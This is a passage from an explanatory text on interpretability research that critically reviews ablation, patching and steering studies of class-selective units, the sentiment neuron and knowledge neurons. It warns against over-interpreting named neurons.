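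The original paper gives some support to the first part of the objection. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network, rotating the axes can swap the "illusory" and "faithful" directions. The network turns a number x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching along any direction v changes the output by the input's effect along v, times the output's response to v, times the difference between the two inputs. For the third axis, the first two factors are 1 and 1. For the direction halfway between the first two axes, they are 0.71 and 1.41. Both products are 1, so patching along either direction has the same effect. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. That is a good reason to treat their MLP result as an illusion, but it depends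 on knowing which components the model really uses, so one can't tell from the patch alone whether the result is an illusion.

This risk is smaller when someone tests dimension 544, because they haven't trained a direction to have an effect. But choosing a single coordinate doesn't rule the risk out, because v would be a coordinate too if the axes were suitably rotated.

### Effects on other concepts

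An intervention may change the target behaviour for the right reason and also change other behaviours. Step 4 of the protocol checks for this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) show why correlations can't replace this check. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the vectors of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

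By the usual correlational measures, most features responded to only one concept. To test whether they could also control one concept at a time, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and steered it, meaning that they raised it to five times its highest normal level. Probes on the model's last layer measured how much each concept changed. For each feature they calculated

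selectivity = effect on its own concept value / sum of its effects on the other concepts

Steering usually strengthened the intended concept. But average selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. That total, however, covers seven to nine other concept values. With eight of them and a selectivity of 0.5, the average side effect is a quarter of the intended one. Raising a feature to five times its maximum is also an extreme intervention, and a probe may detect changes that don't affect the model's output. Even so, the correlations had not revealed these side effects.

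Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interact. But features can fail to be selective even when they don't interact. Suppose raising one feature adds 2 to the score for past tense and 1 to the score for positive sentiment, while raising another adds 3 to sentiment only. Raising both adds 2 to past tense and 4 to sentiment, which involves no interaction, but the feature that a researcher would call "past tense" still changes the sentiment.

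## Do dimensions that separate the classes matter to the model?

Several research groups have ranked units by how well they separate the classes, then removed them, changed their values or trained networks without them. The first experiments used image classifiers, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

### The class selectivity index

With many classes, a unit no longer has a single class-mean shift. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, therefore adapted an index from neuroscience:

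selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average value for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The units follow a ReLU, so their values are never negative and the index lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

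Like the raw shift, the index doesn't account for how much values vary within a class. Suppose a unit averages 1.1 for cats and 1.0 for other images, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its selectivity is only 0.05, but its Cohen's d is 5, so one threshold separates cats from the rest almost perfectly. Suppose another unit is active for one cat picture in a hundred and for nothing else. Its selectivity is 1, although it is inactive for 99% of cat pictures. Morcos and colleagues point out that the index also gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, so they repeated their tests with mutual information.

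### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small MLP that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The last two are convolutional, so they apply each detector at every position in the image. One detector's responses form a feature map, which Morcos and colleagues treated as one unit.

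They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. The loss is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. They then compared the rise in loss with selectivity across units using Spearman's correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well two rankings agree.

The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage, although it showed some relationship in the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

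Depth may explain part of the −0.428 correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. Selectivity rose from layer to layer while damage fell, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. But Morcos and colleagues also found a negative correlation when they analysed the early layers separately, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

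Morcos and colleagues found a second sign that networks don't depend on selective units. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, made units less selective. Networks trained with it were also more robust when the researchers removed many units. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the result holds for units that respond to features such as a texture or a part of an object.

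### Losses in single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

Zeroing a unit in AlexNet that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class but by less than 1 point overall.

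Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy. But the largest loss in any single class tended to be greater for more selective units.

Even if removing a unit only reshuffled a few predictions at random, the largest of 365 changes would usually be a loss. A control experiment by Zhou and colleagues makes this explanation unlikely. They randomly rotated the axes of a layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Picking the largest of 365 changes inflates this result in the same way, but the largest losses were smaller than those from removing the network's own units. Class information is therefore more concentrated in the units than in arbitrary directions, as expected if the nonlinearity makes the units' axes special.

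The effects were less specific than the bed example suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, given the unit's selectivity for every class. On networks it hadn't seen in training, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore informative, but the classifier was still usually wrong.

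They also removed groups of units, at each step choosing the one whose removal most hurt a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had almost no effect. This comparison favours the chosen units, because the search selected them for causing the same kind of drop in accuracy that the comparison measures. Because the search chose units by their effect rather than their selectivity, the experiment shows that a few units can matter greatly to a class, but not that ranking units by class separation would find them.

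### How the measure and the replacement affect the result

A ReLU unit with a selectivity of 1 already outputs zero for every image outside its preferred class. Zeroing it can't change the network's output for those images, so on ImageNet it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, a limit that doesn't apply to a unit that is active for every class.

Suppose a network has ten classes with 100 test images each, and we remove one of two units:

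| Unit removed | Images lost in class 1 | Images lost in each other class | Loss in overall accuracy | Largest loss in a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for class 1 | 40 | 0 | 4 points | 40 points |
| Unselective | 5 | 5 | 5 points | 5 points |

The unselective unit matters more for overall accuracy, but the selective unit matters eight times as much when importance is measured by the largest loss of accuracy in any one class. Morcos and colleagues used the first kind of measure and Zhou and colleagues used the second, so their main results are compatible. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit matters for recognising bedrooms has to measure accuracy on bedrooms.

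The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. In the CIFAR-10 network, setting feature maps to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, so Morcos and colleagues used zero in all their main experiments. In the earlier toy model, zeroing x₁ did more damage because x₁ was always 2.5, but a ReLU unit is often at zero. If a selective unit is at zero for most images, its average is a value it rarely takes, and mean ablation makes it slightly active for every image. Zero ablation doesn't change the unit's output for most images, so it tends to make selective units look unimportant overall.

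### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that removing single units can't settle whether networks need selectivity. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect. If removal does have an effect, it may be because the rest of the network adjusted to that unit during training, and another network might have managed without it. They therefore changed the quantity that training minimises:

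loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right class. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The selectivity average covers all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective.

Twenty networks were trained for each setting. Without the extra term, ResNet-18 reached an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Much stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

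On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve a ResNet-20's accuracy. Reducing the network's average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only roughly 2 points.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each class signal over many units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not merely spread its class signals over more units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so some directions there were still highly selective for a class even though individual units were less so.

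Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their experiment supports this well for training, because a network can learn the task with much less selectivity than usual, and forcing it to have more doesn't help. But the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet needed its bed unit to recognise many bedrooms, even if a network trained differently could have recognised them without one. Low selectivity also doesn't mean that units carry no class information, because a unit whose activation differs slightly but consistently between classes can have a selectivity index near zero.

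*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. It follows a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet, with the layers divided into four modules, numbered 4 to 7. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It fell again over the next few epochs in modules 4 to 6 but stayed high in module 7, the last.

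They then penalised selectivity in modules 4 to 6 with α = −20. Accuracy stayed clearly lower throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but the network did almost as well as without a penalty when the penalty began after one to five epochs. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the earlier modules help early in training and that those in the finished network are left over from that phase. Because the modules' representations closely resembled each other early in training, the researchers suspect that later layers at first rely on class signals from earlier ones as a crude shortcut.

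Another possibility is that such a strong penalty disturbs an untrained network whatever it penalises. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9, and with α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 would add another 6 to the loss. An equally strong penalty on some other property of the units would help distinguish the two explanations.

Ranadive and colleagues also zeroed units in the trained network, either in order of selectivity or in random order. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in modules 4 to 6, but more in module 7. They repeated the test at different points in training. Removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, clearly in modules 4 and 6 and less clearly in module 5. However, random removal did more damage in these three modules at every point, including the early epochs.

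The random control may be unfair in modules 4 to 6. If selective units are silent on most images and random units are active more often, zeroing the selective units changes little. Comparing selective units with random units of similar typical activity would show whether selectivity itself makes the difference. The result for module 7 is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Morcos and colleagues of no relationship in later layers. One likely reason is that they removed single units, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed units cumulatively, so other units with the same role couldn't fully compensate. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity didn't predict the effect of removing one unit but appeared beneficial when they removed many.

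### Zeroing and moving coordinates in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov asked the same question about the coordinates of a language model's word vectors. They compared three rankings of the coordinates: Probeless, which uses the difference between class means, and the Linear and Gaussian rankings, which come from probes. When they trained classifiers on the highest-ranked coordinates, the Gaussian ranking worked best for small sets and the Linear ranking for large ones. Probeless usually did worse than both. If the model most uses the coordinates with the most readable information, the three rankings should perform in a similar order when they are used to choose which coordinates to intervene on.

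They tested this for number and tense in English, Spanish and French, and for gender in Spanish and French. They changed coordinates of a word's vector at layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT, let the remaining layers run, and recorded which word the model predicted at that position. A change counted as targeted if the model predicted another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counted. "Prepared" didn't count because it is a different word, and "make" didn't count because it is still in the present tense.

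They first set coordinates to zero. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without affecting the predicted words. Few of the errors that appeared were targeted. The model often predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and once 600 to 700 coordinates were zeroed, it mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing coordinates from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing from the top.

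The model may still use those 400 coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov did not mask the words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had been given. The remaining coordinates may be enough for that, even if the model needs the 400 to predict a masked word.

They then shifted each coordinate towards the other class by the difference between the class means times a factor, which was 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. This had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender at layer 2, with the 50 coordinates that Probeless ranked highest, the results were:

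| Intervention | All errors | Targeted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the coordinates to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Moving them towards the other class | 49% | 37% |

About three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. In the other quarter, the model predicted a different word or failed to change the gender.

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the intervention. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones. Zeroing it changes a typical masculine word's value by 1, while a factor of 8 changes it by 16, to −15, far beyond the feminine average. Antverg and Belinkov tried top factors from 1 to 12 and found that low ones produced few targeted changes. The later layers clearly respond to these coordinates in a gender-related way, but much of the evidence comes from values that ordinary words are unlikely to have.

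The next table compares the three rankings at layer 2. Each percentage is the share of targeted changes at the point where moving more coordinates stopped helping much. The number of coordinates moved is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
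| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

Across all three layers, Probeless had the highest share in 19 of 24 cases and Linear in the other five. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, Probeless was ahead in 11 cases and Linear in 8, and they tied in 5. All three rankings did better than random selections, which only sometimes raised the error rate a little. Moving the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect.

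Antverg and Belinkov infer that Probeless is better at finding coordinates that the model uses. But the intervention favours Probeless, because it moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the class means, and Probeless selects the coordinates for which that difference is largest. The 50 coordinates it selects therefore move further than the 50 selected by any other ranking. The coordinates at the bottom of the Probeless list hardly move, so their lack of effect is unsurprising. A fairer comparison would move each set of coordinates by the same total distance. Without it, the experiment is good evidence that changing the coordinates with the largest shifts can change the attribute, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them more than on those a probe would select.

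Probeless also produced more errors overall, and the gap between all errors and targeted changes was relatively large. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select coordinates that the model also uses for other attributes. The longer distance could also be partly responsible for these side effects.

### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

More recent experiments have found neurons whose removal does more than the removal of random ones. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a transformer that learned to represent sound by predicting hidden parts of recordings, without class labels. For each neuron and class, they measured the share of recordings for which the neuron's value was positive. They divided these shares by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy

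H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the result for class c. If a neuron is positive for 80% of recordings in one class and 10% in each of two others, the p_c are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and H is 0.64 (with natural logarithms). If it responded equally to all three, H would be 1.10. A low entropy therefore indicates a selective neuron.

Kawamura and colleagues selected neurons from the lowest 1% or 2% by entropy. They found such neurons for 98% to 100% of the classes in each of eight sound collections. The average was 87% in a model of the same design trained with labels. The comparison is informative, but the coverage figures alone don't show that the neurons are unusually selective, because every network has a lowest 1%. Repeating the analysis with shuffled class labels would show how much coverage to expect by chance.

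To test whether the neurons matter, researchers zeroed 22 that were selective for both angry and happy speech. Accuracy for these two emotions fell, while accuracy for the others changed only slightly. Zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. They show the sizes of these changes only in charts.

In a second, less convincing test, they zeroed 26 neurons selective for both classical music and jazz, two genres the system had classified with 100% accuracy. The main change they report is an improvement for country and pop, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. They suggest that the system had misclassified some country and pop recordings because it relied too much on the 26 neurons. The result shows that these neurons affect the classification of music, but not that recognising classical music or jazz depends on them.

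In both tests, a linear classifier trained on the model's embeddings made the decisions. The intervention took place inside the model, so it shows that the neurons contribute to what the embedding contains. But the audio model makes no decision about emotion or genre, which are categories that the researchers gave to the added classifier.

Some of these "class-specific" neurons may instead respond to an acoustic property that several classes share. Kawamura and colleagues compared the neurons identified with two collections of everyday sounds. The neurons for "cough" in one collection overlapped more with the neurons for dog sounds in the other than with those for coughing. The neurons for "train" overlapped more with those for wind, perhaps because recordings of trains often contain wind noise.

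### Grammar and language units in large language models

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar test for grammar in Llama 3, with the sizes of the effects. The table shows how often the part of speech changed after the ablation of neurons identified as important for it, compared with random neurons:

| Part of speech | Important neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated | Ratio |
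|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% | 44 |
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% | 14 |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% | 10 |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% | 5 |

All four effects are several times as large as those of random neurons, so the selection found neurons that affect the output. But these figures don't show that each group's effect is specific to its part of speech. Ablating the verb neurons might also change many nouns, or lead the model to produce nonsense that happens to have a different part of speech. Testing for specificity would require comparing each group's effect on all four parts of speech.

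In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for units with a broader role. They used a localizer, a brain-imaging method that compares activity during two tasks that should differ in one mental function. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read made-up words. A later paper, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), reports that ablating the units this contrast identified in language models significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks.

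This is interventional evidence that the units matter, but "language" covers many differences between the two kinds of text. Sentences have grammar, meaning and familiar words, and their next word is easier to predict. The contrast alone can't show which of these a unit responds to. Specificity is also hard to test in a model that receives every task as text, because a model that can no longer read a mathematics problem will fail it even if it can still calculate.

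Jamaa and colleagues applied the method to two more specific abilities, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) and mathematical reasoning. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief against ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. For mathematical reasoning, they contrasted hard sums against easy ones. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Each unit was a coordinate of a whole transformer block's output, and therefore of the residual stream, rather than a neuron in the strict sense.

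In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation according to the localizer. As controls, they zeroed the lowest 1% and 15 separate random draws of 1%. Removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls on any of six tests, three of theory of mind and three of mathematical or visual reasoning. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, removing the lowest units reduced performance significantly more than removing either the top or the random ones.

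The units found with the belief stories were no more specific to theory of mind than the control units, which were found with an arithmetic contrast. Removing the control units lowered accuracy more on all three tests of theory of mind.

Noise in the selection may explain some of this. With ten stories on each side, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.45. Even if no unit differed between the two kinds of story, the top 1% would have a d above 1 by chance. Many of the selected units may therefore be unrelated to beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of examples.

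The intervention could be another reason. Some residual coordinates have large values for almost every input, and setting one of them to zero can disrupt the model on any task. A coordinate that is always strongly negative would count as having low activation, which might explain why removing the lowest units did so much damage. Replacing values with their averages instead of zero would test this.

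The language study also measured the outcome differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the scores a model gave to the possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues counted only whether the model wrote the right one. A written answer can stay the same when its score falls, so counting right answers could miss smaller effects. These results therefore don't refute the finding about language units, but they show that the same procedure can select units that matter no more to the intended task than random ones.

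## What became of neurons that were given names?

Once researchers have a result about a unit, they rarely go on calling it by its number. A unit with a higher average for positive reviews becomes "the sentiment neuron", and the name adds three claims that the comparison of averages did not test:

1. The unit has one function.
2. That function is the named concept, and not something that merely accompanies it.
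3. Nothing else in the network performs the function.

Calling dimension 544 "the negation dimension", for example, would imply that it doesn't also respond to questions, that it tracks negation rather than the word "not", and that dimension 251 doesn't have the same function. The first claim is doubtful even before anyone tests it, because many neurons are polysemantic. Superposition is one possible cause of this, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three others.

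### Wishful names and reverse inference

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised such names in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers liked to call parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics", because they described what the programmer hoped the part would do. He recommended calling the main loop G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND, and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding (quoted in Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the same title that McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

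Another of his examples is a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming the second term gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked much more dubious. *Truly Part of You*, an essay about this test on Read the Sequences, adds that the HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it either.

A named neuron has more evidence behind it than the HAPPINESS node, because someone has measured how it responds. McDermott's test, which replaces the name with a meaningless label, still helps to separate the measurement from the name. "G0034 separates positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy" is as convincing as the same sentence about a sentiment neuron. "The model understands sentiment by means of G0034" is much less convincing, because without the neuron's name, the lack of evidence is easier to notice.

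Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain regions. If a region is known for its role in language and becomes active during some other task, it is tempting to conclude that the task involves language. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. It isn't deductively valid, but it can provide some information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

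P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Suppose half of all tasks involve language, and the region is active in 80% of the language tasks. If it is also active in 20% of the other tasks, its activity raises the probability that a task involves language from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If it is active in 60% of the other tasks, the probability rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Poldrack applied this kind of analysis to BrainMap, a database of brain-imaging results, and concluded that a region's lack of selectivity particularly limits what researchers can learn from reverse inference.

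Researchers usually name a neuron after a concept because the neuron is active when the concept is present. Readers then take the neuron's activity as a sign that the model is processing the concept. This sign is less reliable the more often the neuron is active without the concept, and a comparison of two classes leaves out most of the inputs on which that could happen.

### The sentiment neuron

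The best-known named neuron comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character. The network read text one byte at a time, each time updating an internal state of 4,096 coordinates, which they called units.

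After training the network, the researchers used its final state to represent a whole review and trained a linear classifier on it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a post about the same work, the classifier had an L1 penalty and used surprisingly few of the units. On IMDB film reviews, the values of one of these units formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with all 4,096 units.

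The other 4,095 units add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but they might still contain most of the same information. Radford and colleagues were therefore not justified in inferring that this one unit contained almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 and let the network write reviews. With the unit at 1, it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it wrote "A waste of time and money" but also "Great little item". All the negative samples contained negative sentences, and some also contained positive ones. They suggest that the training data may explain the positive sentences, since it had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

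This is much better evidence than a classifier's accuracy, because the network's later steps responded to the unit in a way that fits its name. It is still informal, since Radford and colleagues printed only a few samples for each setting and did not count how often the sentiment matched or fix other units for comparison. In ordinary text the unit also rises and falls with the sentiment of each passage, so holding it at one value puts the network in an unusual state.

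Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that the unit contains nearly all the information. They used the original network's weights and trained new classifiers on four collections of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
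| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

On all four, the classifier without the sentiment neuron did better than the classifier that used only that neuron. The neuron also seems less effective outside IMDB. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews, using it alone increased the number of errors by 39%.

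Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford sentences. Using 100 units instead of one is an advantage, but the result still shows that the rest of the state contains a lot of information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single units that predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment neuron.

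These experiments refute the third claim in the name as it applies to the information the network encodes, but not as it applies to the information the network uses. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, so the network may still depend on it when writing a review. Testing this would require removing the unit while the network is writing, and neither paper reports doing so.

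Their last experiment concerns the second claim, that the function is sentiment. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford collection lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%, and adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.2%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on full-length IMDB reviews, but ten lowered it to between 50% and 53%. When the classifier received the average of the network's state over the whole text, accuracy on the Stanford sentences stayed at about 89% with either word.

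The classifier in this experiment used all the units, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the sentiment neuron. But the result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. Someone who takes "sentiment neuron" to mean the network's opinion of the review would not expect one word at the end to matter so much.

When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again, they also found a strongly predictive unit, but its sign was reversed, with high values for negative reviews. Radford and colleagues suggest that a single coordinate might take on this role because the network updates its state with operations that act on each coordinate separately, which may encourage meaningful properties to line up with the axes. The residual stream that contains dimension 544 has no such operations, so the sentiment neuron is weak support for naming coordinates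 there.

### Knowledge neurons

The name "knowledge neuron" implies more, because it refers to an ability and not only to a property of the text. Dai and colleagues introduced it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) for neurons in BERT's MLP blocks that, they argued, express a particular fact. They gave the model sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked for the neurons that made the right answer more probable.

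They measured this with integrated gradients. Let a be a neuron's normal value and P(v) the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value v. Then

attribution = a × (average of P′(v) as v rises from 0 to a)

where P′ is the gradient, or rate of change, of P. An ordinary gradient describes only a tiny change around a, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. Averaging over the whole range avoids this. To exclude neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt, Dai and colleagues used several prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that many of them shared.

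Dai and colleagues then found that setting the selected neurons to zero weakened the model's expression of the fact, and doubling their values strengthened it. The neurons also tended to be active in other texts that expressed the same fact. In two preliminary case studies, Dai and colleagues tried to use the neurons to update or erase facts.

The suppression result depends partly on how the neurons were selected. If only one neuron varies, its attribution equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when we set that neuron to zero. The method therefore selects neurons for nearly the same effect that the experiment then measures. The results for new texts are more informative.

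Even a large effect on new texts wouldn't justify the word "knowledge". Suppose zeroing a neuron makes "Dublin" less likely after "The capital of Ireland is". The neuron may help the model recall that Dublin is the capital, or it may promote "Dublin" in any sentence about Irish cities, or promote city names in general. To distinguish these, we could check whether the model still completes "Dublin is the capital of ___" and can still name other capitals. We could also ask a question that requires the fact without asking for it, such as which country's parliament meets in Dublin. Dai and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that they used only fill-in-the-gap sentences and left open whether a model can use stored knowledge for reasoning and how the neurons interact.

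*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) challenges the thesis that MLP weights store facts much like entries in a memory, so that editing the weights edits the facts. Niu and colleagues found that the same editing methods can also change grammatical behaviour, such as whether a noun agrees with the word before it. Agreement is a matter of grammar, not a fact about the world, so successful editing is not evidence that the edited part contains knowledge. They accept that the weights store complex patterns but deny that these patterns amount to knowledge, and they consider the thesis an oversimplification at best.

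Even if their objection is right, suppressing the neurons still changes the model's answers. A defender could also reply that a network might store facts and grammar by the same mechanism, so a method that edits one would also edit the other. That is possible, but the experiments would then support a name such as "neurons that promote certain words in certain contexts", and calling them "knowledge neurons" would need separate evidence.

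The name "knowledge neurons" is still in use, and later work tests more carefully whether it fits. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which extends the idea to models that process images as well as text, measures both how much suppressing the neurons removes the target knowledge and how much other knowledge survives. Measuring only the surviving knowledge would have made neurons selected with an earlier method look highly specific, because suppressing them left other knowledge largely intact. But suppressing them also had less effect on the target knowledge, and the paper concludes that they were not strongly related to any specific knowledge.

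### A coordinate called "emotionality"

Some coordinates have been named only because they help predict a property. *Semantic Axis Decomposition of Transformer Embeddings*, an informal post on the Hugging Face forum, describes a way to label coordinates of sentence embeddings. The writer trained a random forest to predict properties such as emotionality or whether a sentence is a question, then took the most important coordinates and gave them meanings by hand, such as "dim_17 = emotionality".

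A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts sentences by testing whether certain coordinates are above or below a threshold, and a coordinate usually counts as important if the tests on it separate the classes well. Importance therefore describes the forest, which the embedding model never uses. If the emotional sentences in the training set tend to be in the first person, a coordinate that responds to "I" and "my" will be important too, and someone who reads the sentences where it is highest may well call it "emotionality". Coordinates that duplicate each other tend to share importance, much as they share weight in a probe with an L2 penalty.

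The label "emotionality" does little harm on a heatmap, and the post's heatmaps are meant to help people explore embeddings. The writer also invites the right kind of criticism by asking readers which experiments and edge cases they would test. The same weakness appears outside forums. The "safety neurons" of Liang and colleagues also got their name from a difference between two sets of queries.

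Good edge cases would separate emotion from what usually accompanies it. "My mother died this morning" is emotional but has no exclamation marks, while "The textbook defines grief in chapter four" mentions an emotion calmly. Training a second forest without coordinate 17 would show whether other coordinates predict emotionality just as well. No later layer uses the coordinate, but a search engine that compares embeddings can, so one could change coordinate 17 in a query's embedding and check whether the search returns more emotional texts and whether their subject stays the same.

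### Checking names with generated images

A newer approach turns the name into a prediction and tests it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, apply it to units near the end of image classifiers. Their method has three stages:

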